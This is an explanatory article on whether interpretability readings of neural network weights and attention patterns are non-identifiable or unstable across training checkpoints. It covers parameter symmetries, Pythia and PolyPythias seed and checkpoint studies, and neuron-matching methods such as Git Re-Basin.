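# Are weight-based and attention-based analyses of neural networks non-identifiable and unstable across training checkpoints?

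## What does it mean for a reading of a network to be non-identifiable or unstable?

A neural network computes its output from an input through long chains of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a large body of data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the resulting network works by examining its parts. Some also study training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Much of this work produces readings such as "this part copies names" or "this part looks at the previous word". Critics object that the network's behaviour often doesn't determine which reading is correct. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so a reading that changes between checkpoints may reflect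 a relabelling of parts rather than a change in the computation.

Pythia-160m, a small language model, illustrates the difficulty. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) gave it sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". After about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, head 6 in layer 4 had begun to pick out the right name and copy it to the output. Researchers call such a component a name-mover head. At about 30 billion tokens, with nine tenths of the training still to come, the head abruptly stopped doing this, but the model kept completing the sentences correctly.

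Someone who labelled the head at 10 billion tokens and checked it again at 40 billion would find that the label no longer fit. The model might now solve the task by another method, it might use the same method with a different head doing the copying, or the label might never have had a firm basis. Tigges and colleagues could not have distinguished these explanations from the label alone, but they also tested at each checkpoint whether each step of the overall method still contributed to the answer. Each step did, so in this case the same method was being carried out in a different location.

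### Weights and attention patterns

Pythia-160m is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer contains neurons and attention heads. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one position, applies a fixed nonlinear function and writes the result back. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Attention heads move information from one position to another, which neurons cannot do.

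To see how a head works, stack the residual stream vectors of an n-token input as the rows of a matrix X. The head owns four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. From the first three it computes queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V. Then:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

head output = A V W_O

Here d is the length of a query or key vector, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The result A, the attention pattern, is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the share that position i draws from position j. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the entries for later positions to zero. W_O maps the mixture back into the residual stream. When the formulas are written in terms of X, the weights appear only in two products, W_Q W_Kᵀ, which determines where the head attends, and W_V W_O, which determines what it writes.

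Once training stops, the weights are the same for every input, whereas the head computes a new attention pattern A for each sentence. Many papers call the entries of A "attention weights", which can be confusing. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) uses that name too, but points out that these numbers "are not model parameters". Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K changes the weights but not the attention pattern on any input. So a proof that the weights are not unique does not show that the attention pattern is not unique, which needs a separate argument.

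### Identifiable from what evidence?

The word "identifiable" comes from statistics, and systems biologists have worked out its meaning with some care, because they often have to infer hidden reaction rates from a few measured concentrations. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter pᵢ structurally identifiable if any two parameter settings with the same output must agree on it:

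y(p) = y(p′) ⇒ pᵢ = pᵢ′

When a model is non-identifiable, a whole curve or surface of parameter settings fits the output equally well, and even unlimited, noise-free data cannot determine which setting to choose. *Think before you fit* (2025) expresses identifiability in terms of probability, as the requirement that different parameters give different distributions of observations.

Practical identifiability depends on the available data. Wieland and colleagues require every estimated parameter to have a finite confidence interval. If an interval is infinite only because the measurements are too few or too noisy, more measurements of the same quantities will make it finite. Others define practical identifiability differently, and *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that it still has no universally accepted mathematical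 definition.

A network with two weights and one input can show both structural and practical non-identifiability. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x, and suppose an observer finds that it always returns 6x. The pair (w₁, w₂) could be (2, 3), (1, 6) or (−2, −3), and no number of input-output pairs can determine which. Each weight is therefore structurally non-identifiable from the outputs. Their product is structurally identifiable, but it may be practically non-identifiable, because an observer with only a few noisy readings near x = 0 might be unable to estimate it with confidence. If the observer also records the intermediate value w₁x, one reading at a non-zero input gives w₁, and w₂ follows from the product. Both weights are then identifiable, though the network hasn't changed. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) allows for this exception: more data cannot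 remove structural non-identifiability unless the new data change which outputs the model has.

Calling something "non-identifiable" is therefore incomplete until we specify the evidence. This matters more for neural networks than for cells, because interpretability researchers usually have the weights and can record every intermediate value. They know the value of w₁, but may not know which explanation a given body of evidence supports. When Bhardwaj and colleagues study whether an attention pattern is identifiable, their evidence is the output of a single head. They ask whether A T = H has only one solution A, given the head output H and the matrix T = V W_O. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) argues that, for long enough inputs, infinitely many attention patterns can give the same output. Anyone running the model can still see which pattern it used. Whether the other possible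 patterns undermine a reading depends on what the reading claims, and "the head attended to this word" is a much weaker claim than "the output depended on the head attending to this word".

Some recent work treats non-identifiability as the central problem of the field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes a series of failed explanations to it and proposes asking richer questions, for instance by replacing an internal value with the value from another input and checking that the output changes as the explanation predicts. Such a test may distinguish explanations that previously fit equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) ranks evidence from associations through interventions to counterfactuals (what would have happened in the same case had something been different). It argues that interpretability methods typically supply the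 first two kinds, while the conclusions people want often need the third. On both accounts, non-identifiability depends on the question and the evidence together, and a better experiment can sometimes reduce it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who object to reading weights and attention patterns tend to conflate three claims. Non-identifiability from input-output behaviour means that many different internals give the same function. This is a mathematical fact about an architecture and doesn't depend on training. Seed variation means that copies of a network that differ only in their random starting point end up with different internals after training. Drift means that a reading changes between checkpoints of a single training run.

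Researchers have reported that attention heads vary across random seeds and drift during training. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads across repeated training runs and finds, from small and noisy correlations, that unstable heads matter more to performance in later layers than in earlier ones. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines how models make verbs agree with their subjects. In every model studied, the set of three most important heads differed between step 2,000 and step 143,000.

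Variation across seeds does not prove non-identifiability, because the proof requires models that compute the same function, and models trained from different seeds do not. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that models differing only in seed gave to multiple-choice questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), settled at around 0.5, even though accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Some of the difference between the models' heads may therefore come from a difference in what the models compute.

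The step from non-identifiability to drift is no safer, as the two-weight network shows. Train it towards f(x) = 6x by gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and write g for the derivative of the loss with respect to the product w₂w₁. Then w₁ changes at the rate −g w₂ and w₂ at the rate −g w₁, which gives

d/dt (w₁² − w₂²) = −2g w₁w₂ + 2g w₁w₂ = 0

The difference between the squares of the two weights stays constant during training. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this law for any group of weights that can be scaled up and offset by scaling another group down. A run that starts at (2, 1) has a difference of 3, so it finishes at about (2.77, 2.16), where the difference is still 3 and the product is 6. A run that starts at (1, 2) finishes at about (2.16, 2.77). The two runs end with different weights that compute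 the same function, so this toy network has both non-identifiability and seed variation. It has no relabelling within a run, though, because each value of the product occurs at exactly one point along the path from (2, 1). The weights therefore cannot change without changing the function, and they stop once the product reaches 6.

In real training, steps have a finite size η, and each update multiplies the difference of squares by 1 − η²g². Training also estimates g from small batches of examples, and if the data are noisy, the estimate keeps fluctuating around zero after the average error has stopped falling. Each fluctuation shrinks the difference a little more, so the two weights drift towards equal size while the function stays close to 6x. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) treats the general case and shows that the noise in stochastic gradient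 descent can push weights along directions that leave the loss unchanged. Adam, the optimiser used to train the Pythia models, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the two terms in the equation above don't cancel even when the steps are tiny.

The conservation law also weakens in wider networks. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, replace w₁ and w₂ with two-by-two matrices. They count four independent ways to change the weights continuously without changing the function, but only three independent conserved quantities. Rotating the hidden coordinates adds no conserved quantity, so conserved quantities alone would not keep those coordinates fixed. Non-identifiability therefore allows drift but does not cause it, and researchers have to measure how much occurs in a given run.

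### The Pythia models

Most of those measurements come from a single family of models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with weights saved at 154 points in each training run. These checkpoints are at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. All models trained on the same version of the dataset see the same text in the same order. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of roughly 300 billion. At that rate, the name-mover head in Pythia-160m acquired its role near step 1,900 and lost it near step 14,300. A researcher who compared only steps 1,000 and 143,000 might have missed it.

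Measuring variation between seeds takes more than one run per size, so van der Wal and colleagues' PolyPythias suite adds nine runs for each of five small sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new run changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches, so comparing two runs is not enough to tell which change caused a difference between them. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden loss spikes and are outliers.

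| Model size | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Runs with different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 10 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 10 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 10 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 1 |

With both suites, a researcher can follow one kind of attention head across model sizes, seeds and training time at once. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) does this for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes and 16 checkpoints from each run.

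These models are small and old compared with the systems in use in 2026, and the runs with repeated seeds stop at 410 million parameters. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports high turnover among specialised heads in OLMo-7B, a model from a different family. But most of what researchers know about drift and seed variation in language models comes from small models, on tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues think it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

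## Which changes to the weights leave the network's behaviour unchanged?

A researcher can only judge whether two checkpoints differ by more than relabelling if they know which relabellings are possible. The standard ones are symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input. They follow from the architecture, so a researcher can list them without training the network. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them for the common types of layer.

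### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A layer of neurons computes a sum:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and outgoing weights aᵢ, and φ is the fixed nonlinear function. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so two neurons can trade places as long as each takes all its weights along. For a network with several hidden layers, Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, writes the change as

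W_l → P_l W_l P_{l−1}⁻¹

Here W_l holds the weights into layer l, and the permutation matrix P_l reorders that layer's neurons. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order. A layer with d_l neurons has d_l! orderings, so the network has ∏ d_l! equivalent weight settings, where the product is over the hidden layers. This number is enormous even for toy models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters and 256 neurons per layer. Its neurons alone have (256!)² orderings, more than 10¹⁰¹³.

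Other neuron symmetries depend on φ. The popular function relu(z) = max(z, 0) satisfies relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for every positive c, so a ReLU neuron can have larger incoming weights if its outgoing weights shrink to match:

(wᵢ, bᵢ, aᵢ) → (c wᵢ, c bᵢ, aᵢ/c), with c > 0

The older function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), which allows a change of sign but no change of scale:

(wᵢ, bᵢ, aᵢ) → (−wᵢ, −bᵢ, −aᵢ)

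A hidden layer of h tanh neurons therefore has 2ʰ·h! equivalent weight settings, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. The Pythia models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that allows neither the sign flips of tanh nor the rescaling of ReLU, so of these changes only reordering the neurons leaves their behaviour unchanged.

Two tiny ReLU networks show how badly these changes can mislead a direct comparison of weights. Network A has two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 2) and outgoing weights 3 and 1. Network B has incoming weights (0, 1) and (2, 0) and outgoing weights 2 and 1.5. Neither has biases, and they compute the same thing:

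A: 3·relu(x₁) + 1·relu(2x₂) = 3·relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂)

B: 2·relu(x₂) + 1.5·relu(2x₁) = 3·relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂)

A becomes B if we swap its two neurons, halve the incoming weights of the one that reads x₂, double those of the one that reads x₁, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Written as lists, the input matrices are (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2, 0), which have a dot product of zero and therefore a cosine similarity of 0. With the outgoing weights included, the similarity is 7.5/√(15 × 11.25), or about 0.58. If A and B were two checkpoints of one run, the input layer would seem to have changed completely even though the network's function had not changed.

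The product of the weights along each path from input to output is the same in A and B, 3 for the path from x₁ and 2 for the path from x₂. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves that rescaling preserves these products in ReLU networks of any depth. The factor that multiplies a neuron's incoming weights also divides its outgoing weights, so it cancels along the path.

### Attention heads

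A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons. Each layer of Pythia-160m has 12 heads, which can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways. The label "head 6 in layer 4", used for the name-mover that lost its role, therefore only identifies where a head's weights are stored. This symmetry holds only within a layer, so reordering could not explain a role moving from a head in layer 4 to a head in layer 7.

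Each head also has a large continuous symmetry of its own. Choose any invertible matrix M with as many rows and columns as the head has query coordinates, and change the weights as follows (M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M):

W_Q → W_Q M,  W_K → W_K M⁻ᵀ

The two changes cancel in the QK product, since W_Q M (W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. The attention pattern therefore stays the same on every input. The earlier example of doubling W_Q and halving W_K is the case where M is twice the identity matrix. A second invertible matrix N, chosen independently, does the same for the values and the output:

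W_V → W_V N,  W_O → N⁻¹ W_O

McCann's list of symmetries for his small transformer includes only rotations of each head's coordinates, but *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version, which allows any invertible matrix. McCann's model has eight heads with 16 coordinates each, so M and N together contribute 2 × 16² = 512 free numbers per head. Rescaling its 512 ReLU neurons adds one number per neuron. The weights can therefore move in 4,608 independent directions, about 4% of the number of parameters, without changing the output.

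Many current language models restrict M. They use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between positions m and n then contains an extra rotation matrix R_{m−n}:

score = x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

The cancellation works only if M commutes with R_{m−n} at every distance. Tran and colleagues show that M can then only rotate and rescale within each pair of coordinates. In a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the free numbers in M from 4,096 to 64. RoPE isn't applied to the values, so it doesn't constrain N. The Pythia models fall in between because they apply RoPE to only a quarter of each head's coordinates, and M can still mix the other three quarters freely with one another.

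With RoPE, where a head attends depends on a family of QK products, W_Q R_τ W_Kᵀ, one for each distance τ between tokens. The plain product W_Q W_Kᵀ is the one for distance zero and describes how strongly a token attends to itself.

When attention heads share weights, their symmetries are no longer independent. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same keys and values to save memory. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all the heads in a group must then share one rotation of the values.

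### The residual stream

Any rotation of the residual stream's coordinates must be the same for every layer, because skip connections carry the stream past each layer unchanged. For a rotation matrix R, every matrix W that writes to the stream is replaced by WR, and every matrix W that reads from it is replaced by RᵀW. Each vector x in the stream becomes xR, and the matrices that read from the stream cancel the rotation because RRᵀ = I. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) obtains a separate symmetry for each layer only by adding a rotation to the skip connections, which changes the architecture.

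Whether the rotation is harmless depends on normalisation. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer, and many recent ones do this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. As *ARO* (2026) points out, the division commutes with a rotation because a rotation doesn't change a vector's size. The gains do not commute with it, because they act on coordinates one at a time. Researchers therefore fold the gains into the weights, multiplying each gain into the matching row of the matrices applied next and setting the gain itself to 1. This leaves the network's function unchanged and makes any rotation a symmetry.

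LayerNorm, which Pythia uses, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed are symmetries of the unmodified network. Tran and colleagues note that a LayerNorm model must be rewritten before it has the full rotation symmetry. One way is to remove the average from everything the embeddings and layers add to the residual stream. The subtraction then changes nothing, and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm.

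Normalisation also creates a scale symmetry. Doubling every matrix that writes to the stream doubles the stream, and the next normalisation cancels the doubling almost exactly. The small discrepancy comes from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

### Which readings can a symmetry change?

Sorting the common weight readings mostly requires substituting the formulas from the list. The singular values in the table are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. The table's entries apply to weights with the gains already folded in.

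| Reading | Can a symmetry change it? |
|---|---|
| Index of a neuron or head | Yes, by reordering |
| Cosine similarity between two sets of raw weights | Yes, by any symmetry applied to one of them |
| Norm of W_Q alone | Yes, by M (M = 2I doubles it) |
| Cosine similarity between two keys in one head | Yes, by M, even with RoPE |
| QK product | Not by M, but a residual rotation turns it into Rᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ R |
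| OV product | Not by N, but a residual rotation or rescaling changes it |
| Singular values of the QK product | No |
| Singular values of the OV product | Only all by the same factor, if the residual stream is rescaled |
| Products of weights along paths in a ReLU network | No, apart from the order in which they are listed |

The assumption about gains matters. Before the gains are folded into the weights, doubling those in front of an attention layer and halving its W_Q, W_K and W_V leaves the function unchanged but shrinks the QK product to a quarter of its size.

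The differences in the "yes" rows can affect behaviour when a procedure depends on them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys, chosen by the cosine similarities among keys. The keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Multiplying the second key coordinate by ten and dividing the second query coordinate by ten leaves every attention score unchanged, but the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their similarity drops to about 0.10. Two models that gave identical answers could therefore discard different keys and start to give different answers.

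Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice. They object to explaining it through key geometry, and they offer a measure that no choice of M can alter:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω = E[q qᵀ]

Ω is the average of q qᵀ over the queries that the head produces. The result is the mean squared change in attention score when one key is substituted for the other. When M stretches the queries, it shrinks the keys to match, so the two effects cancel. Other measurements that aren't invariant can often be fixed in the same way, by measuring the combination of weights or activations that the network uses.

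### Are there other ways to compute the same function?

Two networks might compute the same function without any symmetry on this list connecting them. Zhao and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same architecture and the same weights, except for reordering and sign flips. Sussmann (1992) showed this for networks with a single hidden layer, and Fefferman and Markel (1993) showed it for deeper networks.

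The conditions have to exclude redundant neurons. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two sorts of redundancy. A neuron with zero outgoing weights can have any incoming weights. A neuron can also have an exact duplicate, with each copy carrying half of the original outgoing weights. The split could equally be a third and two thirds, a change that neither reordering neurons nor flipping signs can produce.

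The question is harder to answer for ReLU networks. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that, for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, a positive-measure set of weight settings has no symmetries beyond reordering and positive rescaling. "Positive measure" means that weights drawn at random have some chance of landing in the set, not that they usually will. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that the networks with additional symmetries also have positive measure, so random weights can produce either kind of network.

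A network can have extra freedom in its weights when one of its neurons always outputs zero. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer computes relu(−2·relu(x) − 1). The inner relu is never negative, so the outer one always receives a negative number and returns zero. The neuron's weight and bias could be any other negative numbers, and its outgoing weight could be anything, without changing the network's output. This remains true after small changes to the network's weights, so such networks fill a region of positive measure. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call these extra freedoms hidden symmetries and describe several mechanisms that produce them. According to Zhao and colleagues, Grigsby et al. found in experiments that a network is more likely to be free of hidden symmetries when its input and layers are wide, and less likely when it is deep.

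The result for attention is stronger. Tran and colleagues show that if two attention layers give the same output for every input sequence, they must have the same number of heads and can differ only in head order and in the choice of M and N. This holds when all the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads in a layer share a QK product, which is true for all but a negligible set of weights. So for almost every attention layer, its function determines the QK and OV products of all its heads, up to the order of the heads. A similar theorem holds with RoPE.

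This result supports readings based on those products, but it covers only one attention layer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries for deep models as a whole. It also requires agreement on every possible input, while a layer inside a trained model receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce. Zhao and colleagues describe changes to the weights that preserve the output on one batch of data but alter it elsewhere, and evidence from a limited batch cannot rule these out. In network A, for example, if x₂ is never positive in the data, the second neuron's outgoing weight could take any value.

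Finally, "almost every" refers to weights in general, and training does not pick weights at random, so trained weights could be among the exceptions. Two heads with exactly the same QK product would produce the same attention pattern, and only the sum of their OV products would affect the output. The heads could split that sum in many ways, although one head usually couldn't produce all of it, because a head can write in only as many independent directions as it has value coordinates. Trained heads are unlikely to match exactly, but the more closely they match, the more precise the evidence needed to distinguish them from outputs.

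### Does training treat equivalent weights equally?

One possible objection is that most of these equivalent weights never occur in real checkpoints. The training procedure need not share the function's symmetries. If training favours one setting among the equivalent ones, readings that are arbitrary in principle could still be consistent in practice.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can leave the network's function unchanged but alter how it trains. Suppose the neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten. Under plain gradient descent, the gradients on the incoming weights are then ten times smaller, while the weights themselves are ten times larger. Relative to their size, the incoming weights change a hundred times more slowly than before, and the outgoing weights a hundred times faster. After one update each, the original and rescaled networks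 will generally compute different functions.

Weight decay goes further and selects a scale for each neuron. It shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which in its simplest form is equivalent to penalising the sum of their squares. That sum is 15 for network A and 11.25 for network B. The lowest sum with which two neurons can compute the same function is 10, which requires incoming weights (√3, 0) and (0, √2) and outgoing weights √3 and √2. Swapping the neurons still gives 10, so the penalty does not determine their order.

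The same reasoning applies to attention heads. Among all the pairs W_Q and W_K with a given QK product, the penalty is lowest when the two matrices are balanced, and the sum of the squared entries of W_Q then equals the sum of the singular values of the QK product. The norm of W_Q can vary without changing the head's function, but in a run that had reached this balance, the QK product would determine it. M could then only rotate or reflect the head's coordinates, since neither changes the sum of squares. Yao and colleagues make a similar point about probes, the small linear models fitted to a network's activations. They note that penalising the squared size of a probe's weights leaves only distance-preserving changes of coordinates.

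The optimiser can also break rotational symmetry. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take far larger values than the rest. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, large features should spread across many coordinates. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached values above 6 in size. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common, was far above 3 in the trained model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The trained model therefore had a privileged basis, meaning that its axes were not arbitrary.

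They then looked for the cause by elimination. They replaced LayerNorm with a form of RMSNorm that works the same way in any rotated coordinates, but the extreme values remained. Rotating this model after training changed its loss by much less than the difference between two seeds, so the function did have the symmetry. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It learned as well as the original, but the stream now had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and the extreme values appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations.

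Elhage and colleagues suspect, but don't claim to have proven, that Adam causes the privileged basis, because it rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the mechanism by comparing Adam with stochastic gradient descent. If the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

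So the reply is right about scale and probably right about rotation, but wrong about the order of neurons or heads. Adam and weight decay apply the same rule to every weight, so reordering the neurons or heads before training only reorders them in the trained network. The usual random initialisation also makes every ordering equally likely. Similarly, Adam may give the residual stream a privileged basis, in which individual axes are meaningful, but its update rule doesn't determine which axis will carry which feature.

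Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact about that model. In their view, a reading that varies among equivalent weights describes those weights and the procedure that produced them. They think anyone who claims more must show that the reading is stable across seeds and training runs, and that researchers rarely do this.

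## Does training really reorder neurons and rotate internal coordinates between checkpoints?

Even though these symmetries exist, an optimiser may not move the weights along them, and whether it does may differ between reordering and rotation.

Unless a network has redundant neurons, every continuous path between two orderings of its neurons passes through networks that compute a different function. An optimiser that takes small steps can therefore reorder neurons only while the function is changing. For example, if two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) swap by moving in straight lines, they meet halfway at (0.5, 0.5), where they are duplicates and the layer computes something different.

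Training can rotate internal coordinates gradually, even though gradient descent with tiny steps never moves directly along a symmetry. The loss doesn't change in that direction, so its gradient has no component there. But a series of weight changes that each alter the function can add up to a net rotation, just as a driver can move a car sideways into a parking space by combining steering with forward and backward movement. Finite steps, noise and Adam can add to the rotation.

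### Matching neurons

To measure reordering, a researcher needs to decide which neuron in one network corresponds to which neuron in another. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, popularised two ways of doing this in order to merge separately trained networks. One of them, activation matching, runs both networks on the same data and scores each pair of neurons by the dot product of their activations. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Here is an invented example with three neurons in each network:

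| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Choosing the highest score first pairs A1 with B1, which leaves B2 for A2 and gives a total of 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.8. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a higher total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3. Finding the complete pairing with the highest total is called the linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly for one layer at a time.

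The other method, weight matching, needs no data. It looks for the permutations P_l that maximise the overlap between the two sets of weights:

Σ_l ⟨W_l^A, P_l W_l^B P_{l−1}ᵀ⟩

The brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add them up". Reordering one layer's neurons changes the weights into the next layer, so the layers can't be matched independently. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that matching them jointly is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices. Their algorithm solves the linear assignment problem for one layer while holding the other permutations fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing changes. It usually takes seconds to minutes, but it may stop at a pairing that isn't the best.

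They judge a pairing by averaging the two networks' weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights, L is the loss and π is the reordering, the loss barrier is

max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λπ(θ_B)) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where λ runs from 0 to 1. The two-neuron ReLU networks from the previous section show why neuron order matters here. Both compute 3·relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂). Averaging their weights as they stand gives 2.5·relu(x₁ + x₂), which outputs 0 for the input (1, −1), where both originals output 3. If we swap the neurons of one network first, the average is 3.375·relu(x₁) + 2.25·relu(x₂). This is 12.5% too large because the scales still differ, but it has the right form.

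Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and for sufficiently wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, they reduced it by 67%. They failed with networks of standard width and networks early in training, but they point out that a good permutation may still exist in those cases.

### Do neurons change places during a run?

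Git Re-Basin compares separate runs. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, looked for reordering within a run. At each training step, they removed differences of scale between the neurons, ranked the neurons in each layer by their largest weight, and compared the ranking with the one from the next step. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

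τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

C is the number of neuron pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

In the network trained on MNIST, the ranking seldom changed, and the changes clustered around a few unstable moments. In ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, the ranking changed often while the learning rate was high and less often after the rate was reduced at epochs 25 and 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Laurent and colleagues saw no particular sign of reordering in either network during the last part of training.

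The ranking can change without any neuron changing places. Suppose the largest weights of three neurons are 0.62, 0.61 and 0.40, and a small update changes them to 0.61, 0.62 and 0.40. The first two neurons swap ranks, and τ falls from 1 to (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Each neuron is still almost identical to its earlier self, and the two neurons' other weights may be completely different. Laurent and colleagues attribute the instabilities on MNIST to this sorting method, although ranking by largest weight was the most stable of the methods they tried. A high learning rate makes each update larger and so reverses more near-ties, so the changes in ResNet-18 are weak evidence of real reordering.

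A real swap would also change the ranking, so this test is more likely to overstate reordering than to miss it, which makes its finding of little reordering late in training the more informative result. It could still miss isolated swaps, since exchanging the highest- and lowest-ranked neurons in a layer of 512 lowers τ by only 0.016. It could also miss a slow exchange spread over thousands of steps, because each ranking would closely resemble the next.

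Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) provide evidence over a longer span in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. They trained two copies of VGG-16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different starting points and computed one permutation P from the finished networks. They then applied P to one run's earlier checkpoints and measured the barrier between each one and the other run's checkpoint from the same time. Without a permutation, the error barrier between the finished networks was about 70 percentage points. With P, the barrier between matching checkpoints was between 3 and 8 points throughout training.

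To see what this implies for drift, suppose that at step t the neurons of run A were in an order α_t relative to their final order, and those of run B were in an order β_t. The permutation that aligned the two networks at that step would then be

α_t P β_t⁻¹

This equals P only if α_t = P β_t P⁻¹, so both runs would have to make the same reordering, translated through P, at the same time. Nothing coordinates two runs with different starting weights and batches. The simpler explanation is that most neurons kept the same positions in both runs.

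The argument is weak at the start of training. An untrained network misclassifies about 90% of images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Averaging two such networks can hardly increase the error, so the barrier is low however the neurons are ordered. The barriers of 3 to 8 points later in training are also consistent with a minority of neurons having moved.

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues avoids this problem. They copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on differently ordered batches. Copies made after about epoch 5 ended with essentially no barrier between them, even without permuting their neurons. If batch noise regularly shuffled neurons, it would have shuffled the copies differently, and averaging them would have failed.

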